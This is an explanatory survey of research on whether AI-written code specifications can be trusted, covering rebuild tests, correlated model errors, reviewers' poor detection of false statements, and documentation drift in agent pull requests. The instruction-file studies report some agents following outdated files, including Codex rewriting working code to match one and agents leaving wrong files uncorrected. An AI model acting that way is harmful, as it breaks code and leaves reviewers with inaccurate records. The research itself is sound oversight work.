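A good description could substitute for code that the agent couldn't see, but descriptions didn't measurably help when the agent could read the original code. In the largest comparison, which used 58 tasks from a range of projects, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 33 with the code and the bug report, and 29 when it also had a short description of the file. The difference was not statistically significant.

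### What completeness costs the reader

A specification detailed enough to rebuild a program can be very long. PROOF's specification of Seaborn has 126,743 words for 29,224 lines of code, more than four words per line. Reading it once at 250 words a minute would take about eight and a half hours, not counting time to check its statements or think about their consequences. Someone who can't read Python may still prefer it to the code, but it is far too long to lighten a human reviewer's workload.

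A longer specification isn't necessarily more complete. RepoAgent wrote 549,948 words about Seaborn, more than four times as many as PROOF, but the first rebuild from them passed 30% of the tests. RPG-Encoder wrote only 18,206 words, which a person could read in little more than an hour, but its first rebuild passed 3.5%. Human reviewers separately rated descriptions of 21 functions across the three projects for completeness, and gave PROOF about 4.4 out of 5 and RepoAgent 3.3. The fixed fields in PROOF's form probably helped, because they required the model to cover errors and side effects that a free-text description can leave out.

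Arman and Molybog tested the effects of a description's completeness and length separately in a simpler experiment. They asked models to retrieve five settings, such as a maximum number of retries, that appeared only in a description. A model given one, three or five of the settings retrieved exactly that many. A 38-word description and a 664-word description with the same five facts worked equally well. In a harder version with many similar names, models failed completely when a long description explained the settings without giving their exact names. They succeeded once the researchers added the names, even surrounded by filler.

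This suggests that extra length does little harm to an AI builder as long as the facts are there. But a longer specification takes a person more time to read, so the best specification for rebuilding a program may not be the best one for overseeing it. For example, the instructions that Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived at require every import, constant, default value and error condition, but exclude conceptual overviews and the reasons for the design. A builder can pass the tests without knowing why the shop offers free shipping, but a reviewer needs that explanation to judge whether the threshold is right.

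Documentation written for easier reading can leave out details needed to rebuild the code. Arman and Molybog tested OpenWiki, a tool that documents code for use by AI agents, on three files. Its pages were clear and included examples, but on two of the files, code rebuilt from them passed no tests, while code rebuilt from the researchers' own AI-written descriptions passed 73% and 85%. OpenWiki had left out internal details, such as a helper function that the tests used directly but that a manager could understand the program without knowing about.

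Adding detail from the code doesn't always give a builder what they need, either. In another of their experiments, a small program controlled access to a resource by applying rules in the order it received them. The researchers' intended policy was to apply rules by priority and, where two had equal priority, to let a refusal override a permission. Like the shop's advertised terms, this policy was not in the code. OpenWiki's documentation correctly described the program as ignoring priority. An agent asked to add a function that followed the intended policy failed all four attempts with that documentation, and succeeded in all four with a description the researchers wrote by hand.

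When someone requests a change, PROOF reduces the reading by showing only the parts of the specification that matter for that change. For example, to add a tracking number to each web request in Flask, it picked out three entries, covering a default setting, the function that would read the number, and the function that would pass it to web pages. A developer can review the proposed edits to those entries in minutes. But if the change also affects a fourth part of the program and the specification doesn't record the connection, the developer has no reason to check that part.

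## If code built on a specification works, is the specification right?

Working code is evidence, but not proof, that the specification it was built from is right. Following a false statement often produces code that fails, but code can also work despite a false statement in its specification, and the more often that happens, the weaker the evidence is. The rebuilding experiments rely on this kind of evidence, as developers do in everyday work.

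### How a wrong specification can lead to working code

Code can pass its tests despite a false statement in the specification if the tests don't depend on that statement. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file that contradicted the existing code. One file, for example, told AI agents to report warnings with Python's `print` function, while the project's code used a logging library. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of the scored choices, yet the tests passed in 89.4% of runs. Claude Code's projects passed every time because the tests checked whether the feature worked, not which convention it used. All the failures came from runs in which Codex rewrote existing code to match the file.

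A capable builder can also work around a false statement. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three outdated instructions from real projects, including a command that runs tests in a folder the developers had since moved. Across 732 runs, agents fixed the bug nearly every time, whether they had the outdated instruction, a corrected one, or none. They tried the outdated test location in 78 of 80 runs, then searched the project for the right one. None of them corrected the file, so a manager who judged the file by the results would have had no reason to suspect it.

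If a specification omits a detail, the builder may still guess it correctly. In some runs of *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the researchers withheld the rule for a task. The agents rarely succeeded, but three models merged conflicting records correctly because they kept the newer value in each field, which happened to be the rule. Agents had much more trouble with arbitrary rules, such as one that depended on whether a problem's ID number was odd or even. Getting an arbitrary detail right is therefore better evidence that the specification contained it than getting a predictable one right. A builder might guess that the shop ships orders of 100 free, but is unlikely to guess that it charges 8 to ship the rest.

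The builder may also remember the original program or learn the right answers from failed tests. Either could have helped in the rebuilds by Zhang and colleagues. Even a perfect rebuild reproduces the original's bugs, so it is evidence that the specification accurately describes the original program, but not that it matches what the program was meant to do.

### The odds for one clause

A hypothetical example shows how much these explanations matter. Suppose that a clause in a specification has an 80% chance of being correct and that code built on a correct clause always passes its tests. Code built on a wrong clause also passes if the tests never exercise that clause or the builder corrects the error.

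If 80 of 100 such clauses are right and the tests exercise half of the clauses, they reach 10 of the 20 wrong ones. If the builder corrects 40% of errors, 4 of those 10 pass and 6 fail. Of the 94 clauses that pass, 80 are right, so a pass raises the chance that a clause is right only from 80% to about 85%.

In general, if *r* is the chance that the tests reach the clause and *c* the chance that the builder corrects an error in it, then

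P(right, given a pass) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × [1 − *r*(1 − *c*)])

| Tests reach the clause | Builder corrects an error | A wrong clause still passes | Clause is right, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| 95% | 40% | 43% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 88% |
| 95% | 5% | 10% | 98% |

Better tests alone don't solve the problem. Even if the tests covered every clause, a builder that corrected 40% of errors would keep the result at 91%. A skilled builder is useful for producing software but can be a poor way to test a specification, because correcting the errors hides them.

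The correction rate also depends on the builder's instructions. Xu and Wu left the errors in the projects' instruction files but added a sentence telling the agents to follow existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code then rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in every run.

High accuracy on each clause is not enough to make a long specification reliable. If a specification has 20 clauses, each with a 97.6% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 62%.

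Failures are also ambiguous, because either the specification or the builder could be at fault. Suppose the builder's mistakes cause 10% of the right clauses to fail. In the first row of the table, 8 right clauses would then fail alongside the 6 wrong ones, so the builder would cause more than half the failures. In the last row, about 18 wrong clauses would fail, and a failure would more often be due to an error in the specification. Real builders can do far worse than 10%. When Arman and Molybog tried two openly available models as builders, neither passed a single test on any file. Both had tried to import things that did not exist, so their scores are not evidence about the quality of the descriptions.

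### What a run of passes measures

Many passing tests can put an upper limit on a program's failure rate. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 200 passes with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, and 3,000 passes lower that limit to 0.1%.

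The calculation assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in real use. Developers choose each test in an ordinary suite for a reason, so its inputs are not a random sample. Even if a rebuilt version of Flask passes all 491 of Flask's tests, it could still fail on 0.6% or more of real requests.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's orders comes to exactly 100. A random sample of 200 real orders has only an 18% chance of including one, but a tester who thinks to try an order of exactly 100 can check that case with a single test. Tests chosen this way are often better at finding faults, but they don't show how common faults are. A random sample gives an estimate of that, though the estimate may no longer hold if the mix of orders changes, for example because the shop starts selling a gift card for 100.

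The calculation also fails for tests that the builder has already used to guide repairs.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of tests. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion uses, a tester would need to run about three billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing cannot measure the reliability of software on which lives depend. They also rejected a popular workaround, which was to run several separately written programs and assume they would fail independently.

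### Is a second builder independent?

People might check a specification by having two builders work from it separately and comparing their programs. If the programs agree, that is evidence that the text is clear and that both builders read it correctly. If each misreads a clause 10% of the time, and the misreadings are independent, both will misread it only 1% of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

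Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with 27 student programmers at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected using experience from an earlier experiment, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

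Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of the million tests, within the 1.5% limit that 200 passes would suggest. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the published failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The students had misunderstood the same difficult parts of the problem, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults.

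Even in this experiment, predicting failures in real use from a test failure rate requires further assumptions. The tests simulated unusual radar events, which Knight and Leveson suggested might occur every ten minutes. At that rate, the worst program would fail about once every 17 hours. Its failure rate would be hundreds of times lower if measured across all its runs, including the uneventful ones.

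In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

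The most common mistake was again geometrical. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably remove the mistake.

Changing the prompt does not replace using a different builder either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions from twelve models to 224 programming problems. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution had almost no effect on whether programs failed together. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when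 all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, where a specification is also most likely to be vague or wrong.

Models share mistakes outside programming too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some agreement on wrong answers is inevitable when there are few options, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that models from different companies share confident errors, though it tested only 46 questions.

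It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Many of the models in that study were small or old.

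One model often writes a specification and another builds from it. If both default to free shipping on orders of 100 or more, the first may leave the threshold out, and the second may fill it in without flagging the gap. A third model might do the same. Disagreement is more informative. If two builders are given "large orders ship free" and produce thresholds of 50 and 200, the specification needs to state the threshold. A second builder can also catch some ordinary coding mistakes. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

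### Working with the code as well as the description

In everyday development, an agent can usually read the code as well as any specification of it. Its success is weak evidence that the specification is right, because the agent may have succeeded without using it.

In Arman and Molybog's bug-fixing experiments, good descriptions helped the agent a great deal when the faulty file was hidden, but brought no measurable gain when the agent could read it. With the file readable, long descriptions may have made results worse. In one set of 15 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 9 bugs with the code and bug report, 8 with a short description added, and 4 with a full-length one added instead. Arman and Molybog explain that a full description can prompt an agent to rewrite a whole file when a small edit would do. A failure caused this way would not show that the description was false.

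As a control, they gave the agent records of related past tasks to check that their method could detect a real improvement. The agent fixed 15 of 29 bugs with the records and 14 without them. A difference of one bug is too small to show that the method could detect an improvement, so the control adds little support for their conclusion. However, other researchers have found similar results in studies of context files, which are documents that give coding agents information about a project.

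The largest of these studies, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less familiar ones. AI-written context files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, but neither drop was statistically significant. The files also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. The agents did use the files. For example, they ran a tool called `uv` 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

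One likely reason the files didn't improve success is that they repeated information available elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation from the less familiar projects, the AI-written files improved success by an average of 2.7% for the three agents they retested. The files were no more accurate than before, but they became more useful because the agents had fewer other sources.

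Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect in 288 runs by Claude Code and Codex, and examined the near misses to find out why. In one, the task required the program to renew a login token before it expired. The agent instead wrote code that retried requests after they failed, which was a poor design choice rather than a gap in its knowledge of the project. The study used only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

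These results show that success rates are a poor test of whether the context files are right, since an agent with access to the code can do about as well without them. They don't show that the files were wrong. Months of successful work by such agents would add little evidence that the files are right unless the agents also checked them against the code. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, looked at 557 real sessions and found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. Agents were also less likely to run tests soon after reading documentation than at other times, though this doesn't show that reading it was the cause.

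### When success is strong evidence

Working code is strongest as evidence that a specification is right when the specification is the only plausible source of the builder's success. Suppose a builder that has never seen a private program receives only its specification and writes a new version that passes thousands of hidden tests. Many of the tests check arbitrary details, such as a fee of 8 or the exact wording of an error message, and the same builder fails almost all of them without the specification. Luck and convention can't explain that result, so the specification must correctly describe most of what the tests check.

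It is essential to compare results with and without the specification, and the comparison should include a test with some other text in the specification's place. *Cortex* (2026) describes an earlier study in which randomly chosen rule files helped a coding agent as much as carefully selected ones. An improvement over no text may therefore come from having instructions, regardless of their content.

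Arman and Molybog's experiment with the hidden file comes fairly close to this ideal. Given the same bug reports, the agent did far better with the improved descriptions than with the original ones, and memory alone can't account for that gap. But the descriptions came from the files before anyone had fixed the bugs, so an accurate description would have included the faulty behaviour, and the agent needed the bug report to know what to change. Its success is evidence that the descriptions were accurate enough to work from, but not that they captured what the code was meant to do.

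Researchers can also measure how often a wrong clause would go undetected, rather than guess as in the hypothetical example. They can put deliberate errors into copies of the specification, have the builder work from each copy, and count how many of the resulting programs still pass. If 60 planted errors all cause failures, the 3/*n* rule suggests that fewer than 5% of similar errors would go undetected. If a clause had an 80% chance of being right beforehand, a pass would raise that to about 99%. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the ones that models make, and a builder may find a crude error easier to correct than a subtle one.

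Even under these conditions, the result is evidence of what the software was meant to do only if the expected answers come from a source other than the code, such as the shop's owner.

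## Do people notice when a specification is wrong?

The shop's owner knows the free-shipping rule, but that helps only if the owner notices the mistake in "free above 100". Since the time of Daikon, researchers have tested how well people judge such statements. In their experiments, people recognise true statements about code fairly well but often accept false ones.

### Judging Daikon's output

Daikon reports properties that held in every recorded run, so someone has to remove those that held only by chance. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) tested how well people do this. The participants were 11 graduate students and 19 undergraduates at two South Korean universities, a few with several years of industry experience. Each worked on one of three Java classes, which represented a stack, a matrix and a polynomial function. The longest class had 150 statements.

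The researchers ran Daikon on 1,000 random tests of each class, which produced 84 to 127 properties per class, of which 65% to 83% were true. To find out which were true, they searched for counterexamples with far more random tests, then checked the remaining properties by hand. Participants first spent 20 to 25 minutes studying the class and writing five properties of their own. They then had 35 or 60 minutes to mark Daikon's properties as correct or incorrect on a printout. The scores exclude any properties they left unmarked.

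| Group and program | True properties marked correct | False properties marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, stack | 90.9% | 55.5% |
| Graduates, matrix | 75.9% | 73.9% |
| Graduates, polynomial | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Undergraduates, stack | 74.5% | 41.4% |
| Undergraduates, matrix | 69.0% | 60.1% |
| Undergraduates, polynomial | 68.3% | 54.7% |

On average, the groups rejected 9.1% to 31.7% of the true properties and accepted 26.1% to 58.6% of the false ones. Each group had only three to seven people, so the figures in each row are rough, but every group did better on true properties. The researchers had expected people to miss false properties, but not to reject so many true ones, since rejecting a true property means believing in a counterexample that doesn't exist.

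The false properties that fooled nearly everyone tended to fit what a reasonable person would expect. For example, reading the top item of the stack returns null if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that a null result always means an empty stack, which is false because a program can also put a null on the stack and read it back.

Staats and colleagues could not explain why some participants did well or why some properties were hard. Years of programming experience, grades, and the length of a property correlated at most weakly with success. These results give little reason to think that a more experienced reviewer would solve the problem.

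### Judging AI-written assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The experiment used 26 short functions, each paired with one correct and one incorrect postcondition written by OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description and one of its postconditions. They had to assume the code was right and say whether the postcondition described it correctly.

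Participants gave the right answer for 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, an odds ratio of 2.94. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, which was about 2.8 for correct postconditions and 0.96 for incorrect ones. Participants were right only about one and a half times as often on correct postconditions, because the odds ratio compares these odds and not the percentages.

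The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Of the participants who saw its correct postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect postcondition builds the expected answer from the first list without removing repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1].

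Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Those who spotted an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) suggests why reviewers may not notice their mistakes. Programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI have to understand it, or their change won't work. Someone who approves a finished change has no such check on their understanding, and fluent AI output makes it easier for them to think they understand it. Spinellis thinks junior programmers are most at risk, but Kaufman and colleagues, like Staats and colleagues, found no evidence that experience helped.

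The gap between correct and incorrect postconditions surprised the researchers, who had designed the study to test whether prose explanations help. Some participants saw a comment that matched the postcondition exactly, others saw one that was too strict, too loose or simply wrong, and others saw no comment. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact.

Participants whose comments left out part of the postcondition had 0.58 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those given an exact comment. They also felt more confident than participants who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The loss of accuracy is only modestly significant (p = 0.037), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, it matters for recovered specifications, because omitting a condition is one of the most common faults in AI-written descriptions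 of code.

Participants also rated how completely each postcondition covered the function's behaviour. For correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of faulty programs that the postcondition could catch. A reader's judgement of completeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a specification is weak.

Two other experiments produced even lower scores. In *Oracle Improvement* (2019), developers judged whether an assertion would fail on correct behaviour, let faulty behaviour through, or do neither, and were right 29% of the time. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether rules written in a formal logic would keep a game-playing agent safe and let it finish its task. Average accuracy was 45%, and again people did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Education and familiarity with formal methods did make a difference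 in this study, perhaps because the notation was harder than Python.

### How developers reached their verdicts

To learn why people missed errors, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud as they judged five postconditions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, the developer read the English description first and then looked to the code for confirmation. They often compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause. This worked well when something was missing, as when one developer noticed that a requirement for whole numbers had been left out. It works less well when every clause seems to be there but one is subtly wrong, as in the common-elements example.

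Trying an input that might break the postcondition is a better way to catch such errors, but developers usually did this only after they suspected a fault. They used a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they already had a suspicion. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with "free above 100" may never think to try an order of exactly 100.

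Developers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 cases and were wrong in 7 of them. They were wrong in 4 of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when a problem is hard, though, so telling reviewers to avoid it might not make them more accurate.

### A reviewer with 100 clauses

Suppose a reviewer reads a specification with 100 clauses, 10 of them wrong, and judges each as accurately as the programmers in the 2026 experiment. The reviewer would accept about 5 of the wrong clauses and reject about 23 (26.1%) of the 90 correct ones. The table compares these results with those for three of the groups from 2012.

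| Reviewer as accurate as | Wrong clauses caught | Wrong clauses accepted | Right clauses rejected | Share of accepted clauses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, 2026 | 5 | 5 | 23 | 7% |
| Graduates, stack | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5% |
| Graduates, matrix | 7 | 3 | 22 | 4% |
| Undergraduates, stack | 4 | 6 | 23 | 8% |

In the first row, the review cuts the share of wrong clauses from 10% to 7% and takes three to four hours of reading at the participants' pace. The 28 rejected clauses are still a useful list of places to investigate, although only about one in six contains an error. The 5 wrong clauses that the reviewer accepted are more worrying, because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

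People tend to miss the same errors, which limits how much a second reviewer helps. If two reviewers made independent mistakes, at least one of them would reject 7 of the 10 wrong clauses, along with 41 of the 90 right ones. But if a clause is as misleading as the incorrect common-elements postcondition, which nine in ten participants accepted, a second reviewer will probably accept it too.

Reviewers could also do worse in practice than participants did in Kaufman and colleagues' survey. When the survey was tried out, participants began to lose attention after ten items, so the final version was limited to ten. Half of its postconditions were incorrect, so participants met errors often. A reviewer who has just read thirty correct clauses may be less alert to the next mistake.

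### What the experiments leave out

Participants in both main experiments were told to treat the code as correct, so the experiments tested whether people can spot a specification that misdescribes the code, not one that repeats the code's mistakes.

Reviewers who know the system may well do better than these participants, who were all new to the code. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), professional analysts audited a system's requirements while an automated method separately tested them against the code. Requirements that the analysts flagged had four times the odds of being implicated in a failed test compared with those they did not flag. However, 45% of the unflagged requirements were also implicated, and because the audit was not exhaustive, the study doesn't show how many errors the analysts missed.

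Experts can miss simple errors too. Lahiri describes an evaluation of Dafny specifications in which automated measures found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labellers had missed. Familiarity might even make some errors harder to see. Someone who has used the stack for years without storing a null in it has good reason to believe Daikon's false property.

Participants in the 2012 study had only 24 to 42 seconds per property, with up to 127 properties to judge in an hour or 88 in 35 minutes. They also worked on paper, so they could not run anything. Staats and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst, in which 33 participants had the checker ESC/Java. Those participants usually found it easy to remove false properties, because the tool flagged the ones it could not prove.

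Running code exposes a bug only if the reviewer picks an input that triggers it. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked programmers to find the one correct program among five and let them run whatever they liked. With no further help, the programmers succeeded 40% of the time. On one task, two of the participants who chose wrongly had written their own tests, but none of those tests exposed the bug.

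True statements about code can also help people a great deal. In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) gave crowdworkers with an information technology background three minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a C program. One group saw only the program, while another also saw comments translated from properties that a verifier had proved up to a limit on loop repetitions. The comments raised accuracy on eight of ten questions and made no difference on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

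The two experiments used different tasks, so this result need not contradict the 2026 finding that comments don't help. Wu and colleagues built each question around one of the facts in the comments, so readers were right to trust the comments. The programmers in the other experiment had to decide whether to trust a statement at all. Wu and colleagues warn that a few proven facts may lead people to believe that the whole program is correct.

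### Judging examples instead of rules

The shop's owner might miss the error in "free above 100" but would probably answer correctly if asked whether an order of exactly 100 should ship free. With several tools, people answer questions like this instead of reading rules.

The study by Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder, the system described earlier that has users answer questions about inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one without TiCoder and one with each of two versions of it. In one version, they saw an input and an output and said whether the output was right. In the other, they saw only the input and said what the output should be. TiCoder then removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

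| Help given | Correct choices | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 |
| Judge a proposed output | 84% | 28 |
| Supply the output | 64% | 30 |

Both versions significantly reduced the mental load participants reported, but only one version's increase in correct choices, to 84%, was statistically significant. Some of that increase may have come from having fewer programs to choose from, since right answers cut the list from five to three or four.

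People made mistakes about examples too. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it. But when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half of them wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a 3 if the tool had proposed it. A wrong answer causes TiCoder to discard the correct program. On another task, though, everyone rejected the wrong outputs that the tool proposed.

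In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on more people with a tool called PICK. PICK starts with several formal versions of a request and calculates examples on which they differ. The user accepts or rejects each example, and PICK normally drops a version after it conflicts with two of the user's answers. The largest test used regular expressions, which are compact formulas for patterns in text, and had three groups of 50 participants each.

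| Pattern to describe | Chose from a list of formulas | Judged examples, formulas visible | Judged examples, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* with a *b* in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct formula offered) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains on the first pattern and on dates were large and statistically significant. The gain on times was significant only when the formulas were hidden, and the gain on variable names was not significant. In a similar test with rules about who may read or edit a file, accuracy rose from 40–46% to 60–70%, though not every gain was significant.

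The dates task is the closest to oversight, because the right response was to reject every candidate. Only 13 of the 50 people who read the formulas did so, compared with 35 and 33 in the groups that judged examples. Part of this gain may reflect a greater tendency to reject. In the test with access rules, people who judged examples were also two to four times as likely to reject every candidate, even though one was correct. That is usually a safer mistake than accepting a wrong rule, because it makes the user think again, while a wrong rule may go unnoticed for a long time.

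Beginners using PICK also did about as well as trained people at working with a difficult logic for describing sequences of events. The beginners reached the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for trained participants in two earlier studies. But the trained participants had written their formulas themselves, which is harder than judging examples, as the beginners did.

Judging examples also takes effort. In the test with that logic, people who reached the right formula typically needed 8 to 16 judgements. At that rate, a specification with 100 clauses would need 800 to 1,600 judgements. The examples must also be small enough to judge at a glance. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries partly because checking a query's result can require reading whole tables.

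Choosing the right example depends on having candidates that differ. If one model writes "free above 100" and another writes "free at 100 or more", PICK's method selects an order of exactly 100. But if every model has copied the bug from the code, the candidates all give the same result for that order, and the method doesn't single it out as one to ask the owner about.

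## Does the specification stay true as the code changes?

A specification that was accurate when someone wrote it can become false without anyone editing it. Suppose the shop's developers turn the fee into a default value, so that other parts of the program can override it:

```python
def shipping_fee(total, standard_fee=8):
    if total > 100:
        return 0
    return standard_fee
```

A program's manual lists the default fee as 8. A year later, a developer changes the default to 10, updates the tests to match, and forgets the manual. The program runs and the tests pass, but support staff who rely on the manual quote customers the wrong fee. Engineers call this growing mismatch documentation drift. It is easy to miss because, as *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) points out, a passing test suite doesn't guarantee that the code and the specification agree.

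### Drift before AI

*How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) reports a survey in which 68% of 45 respondents agreed that documentation is always out of date, though 81% agreed that it can be useful anyway. In interviews, engineers put more trust in abstract descriptions, such as those of a system's architecture, which tend to remain valid after the details change.

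Later studies measured drift in the code itself. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.3 billion small changes in the histories of 1,500 Java projects. Only 13% to 20% of code changes included a change to a related comment. Many of the other code changes didn't require one, so these figures don't measure how many comments were wrong. When developers changed only fixed values in a method, such as the shop's 8, they changed its comments about 3% of the time. In one case, a developer of the Bitcoin library bitcoinj corrected the misspelt name of a timeout setting in the code but left the misspelling in a comment's usage example. Anyone who copied the example would have reintroduced the bug.

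*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) studies drift that a program can detect by matching names. Its tool collects the names of functions, variables and other code elements from a project's documentation and flags any that were in the code when someone last edited the page but have since disappeared from it. Of 918 popular projects with names to check, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference, and these references had been out of date for an average of 4.7 years.

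Some of those flags were false alarms. When the researchers reported outdated references to 15 Google projects, four responded positively, four said the documentation was still correct, and seven didn't reply. The tool also misses the kind of drift in the shop example, because `standard_fee` is still in the code and only its value has changed. The same approach works on instruction files for AI agents. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that an existing checker found outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories.

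Drift may also contribute to bugs. According to *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024), changes that left code and comments inconsistent were about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a bug as consistent ones. That is a correlation, and hurried work could cause both the inconsistency and the bug.

### What AI agents leave undocumented

*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests by five coding agents in 2,585 repositories. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The share ranged from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin. The study also examined what happened after developers or automated systems merged 19,881 of the pull requests.

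| Merged pull requests | Documentation changed | No documentation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge | 40 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Mean time to merge | 17.8 hours | 10.0 hours |
| Pull requests followed by a fix to the same files within 30 days | 60% | 40% |
| Changed code files followed by a fix within 30 days | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| Changed code files followed by a fix within 90 days | 14.9% | 16.6% |

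The merge times are weak evidence of whether documentation helps reviewers. The median and the mean support opposite conclusions, and a median of 40 seconds suggests that many merges were automatic.

The figures for later fixes are also hard to compare. Pull requests with documentation changed 3.9 times as many files, so later fixes were more likely to touch at least one of them. Counting by individual code file removes this bias, and files changed without documentation then needed slightly more fixes. But the comparison doesn't control for the type of task. Agents changed documentation in only 23.2% of bug-fix pull requests, and a file that has just needed one fix may be more likely to need another. That alone could produce a gap of one or two percentage points.

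De Michele and Tantithamthavorn use the absence of a documentation change as a proxy for drift, but many code changes leave the existing documentation accurate, so the 63.2% is not a rate of false documentation either. Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, had the highest share of pull requests without documentation changes (77.5%). The share was 55.2% for new features, which more often need explaining.

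The proxy can be wrong in both directions. If an agent changes the shop's fee and correctly updates a comment in the same code file, the pull request counts as drifted, because the method checks only separate documentation files. If the agent changes the fee and adds an unrelated line to the changelog, the pull request counts as documented. The researchers had no comparable figures for human developers. Their data end in August 2025, and 65.8% of the pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex.

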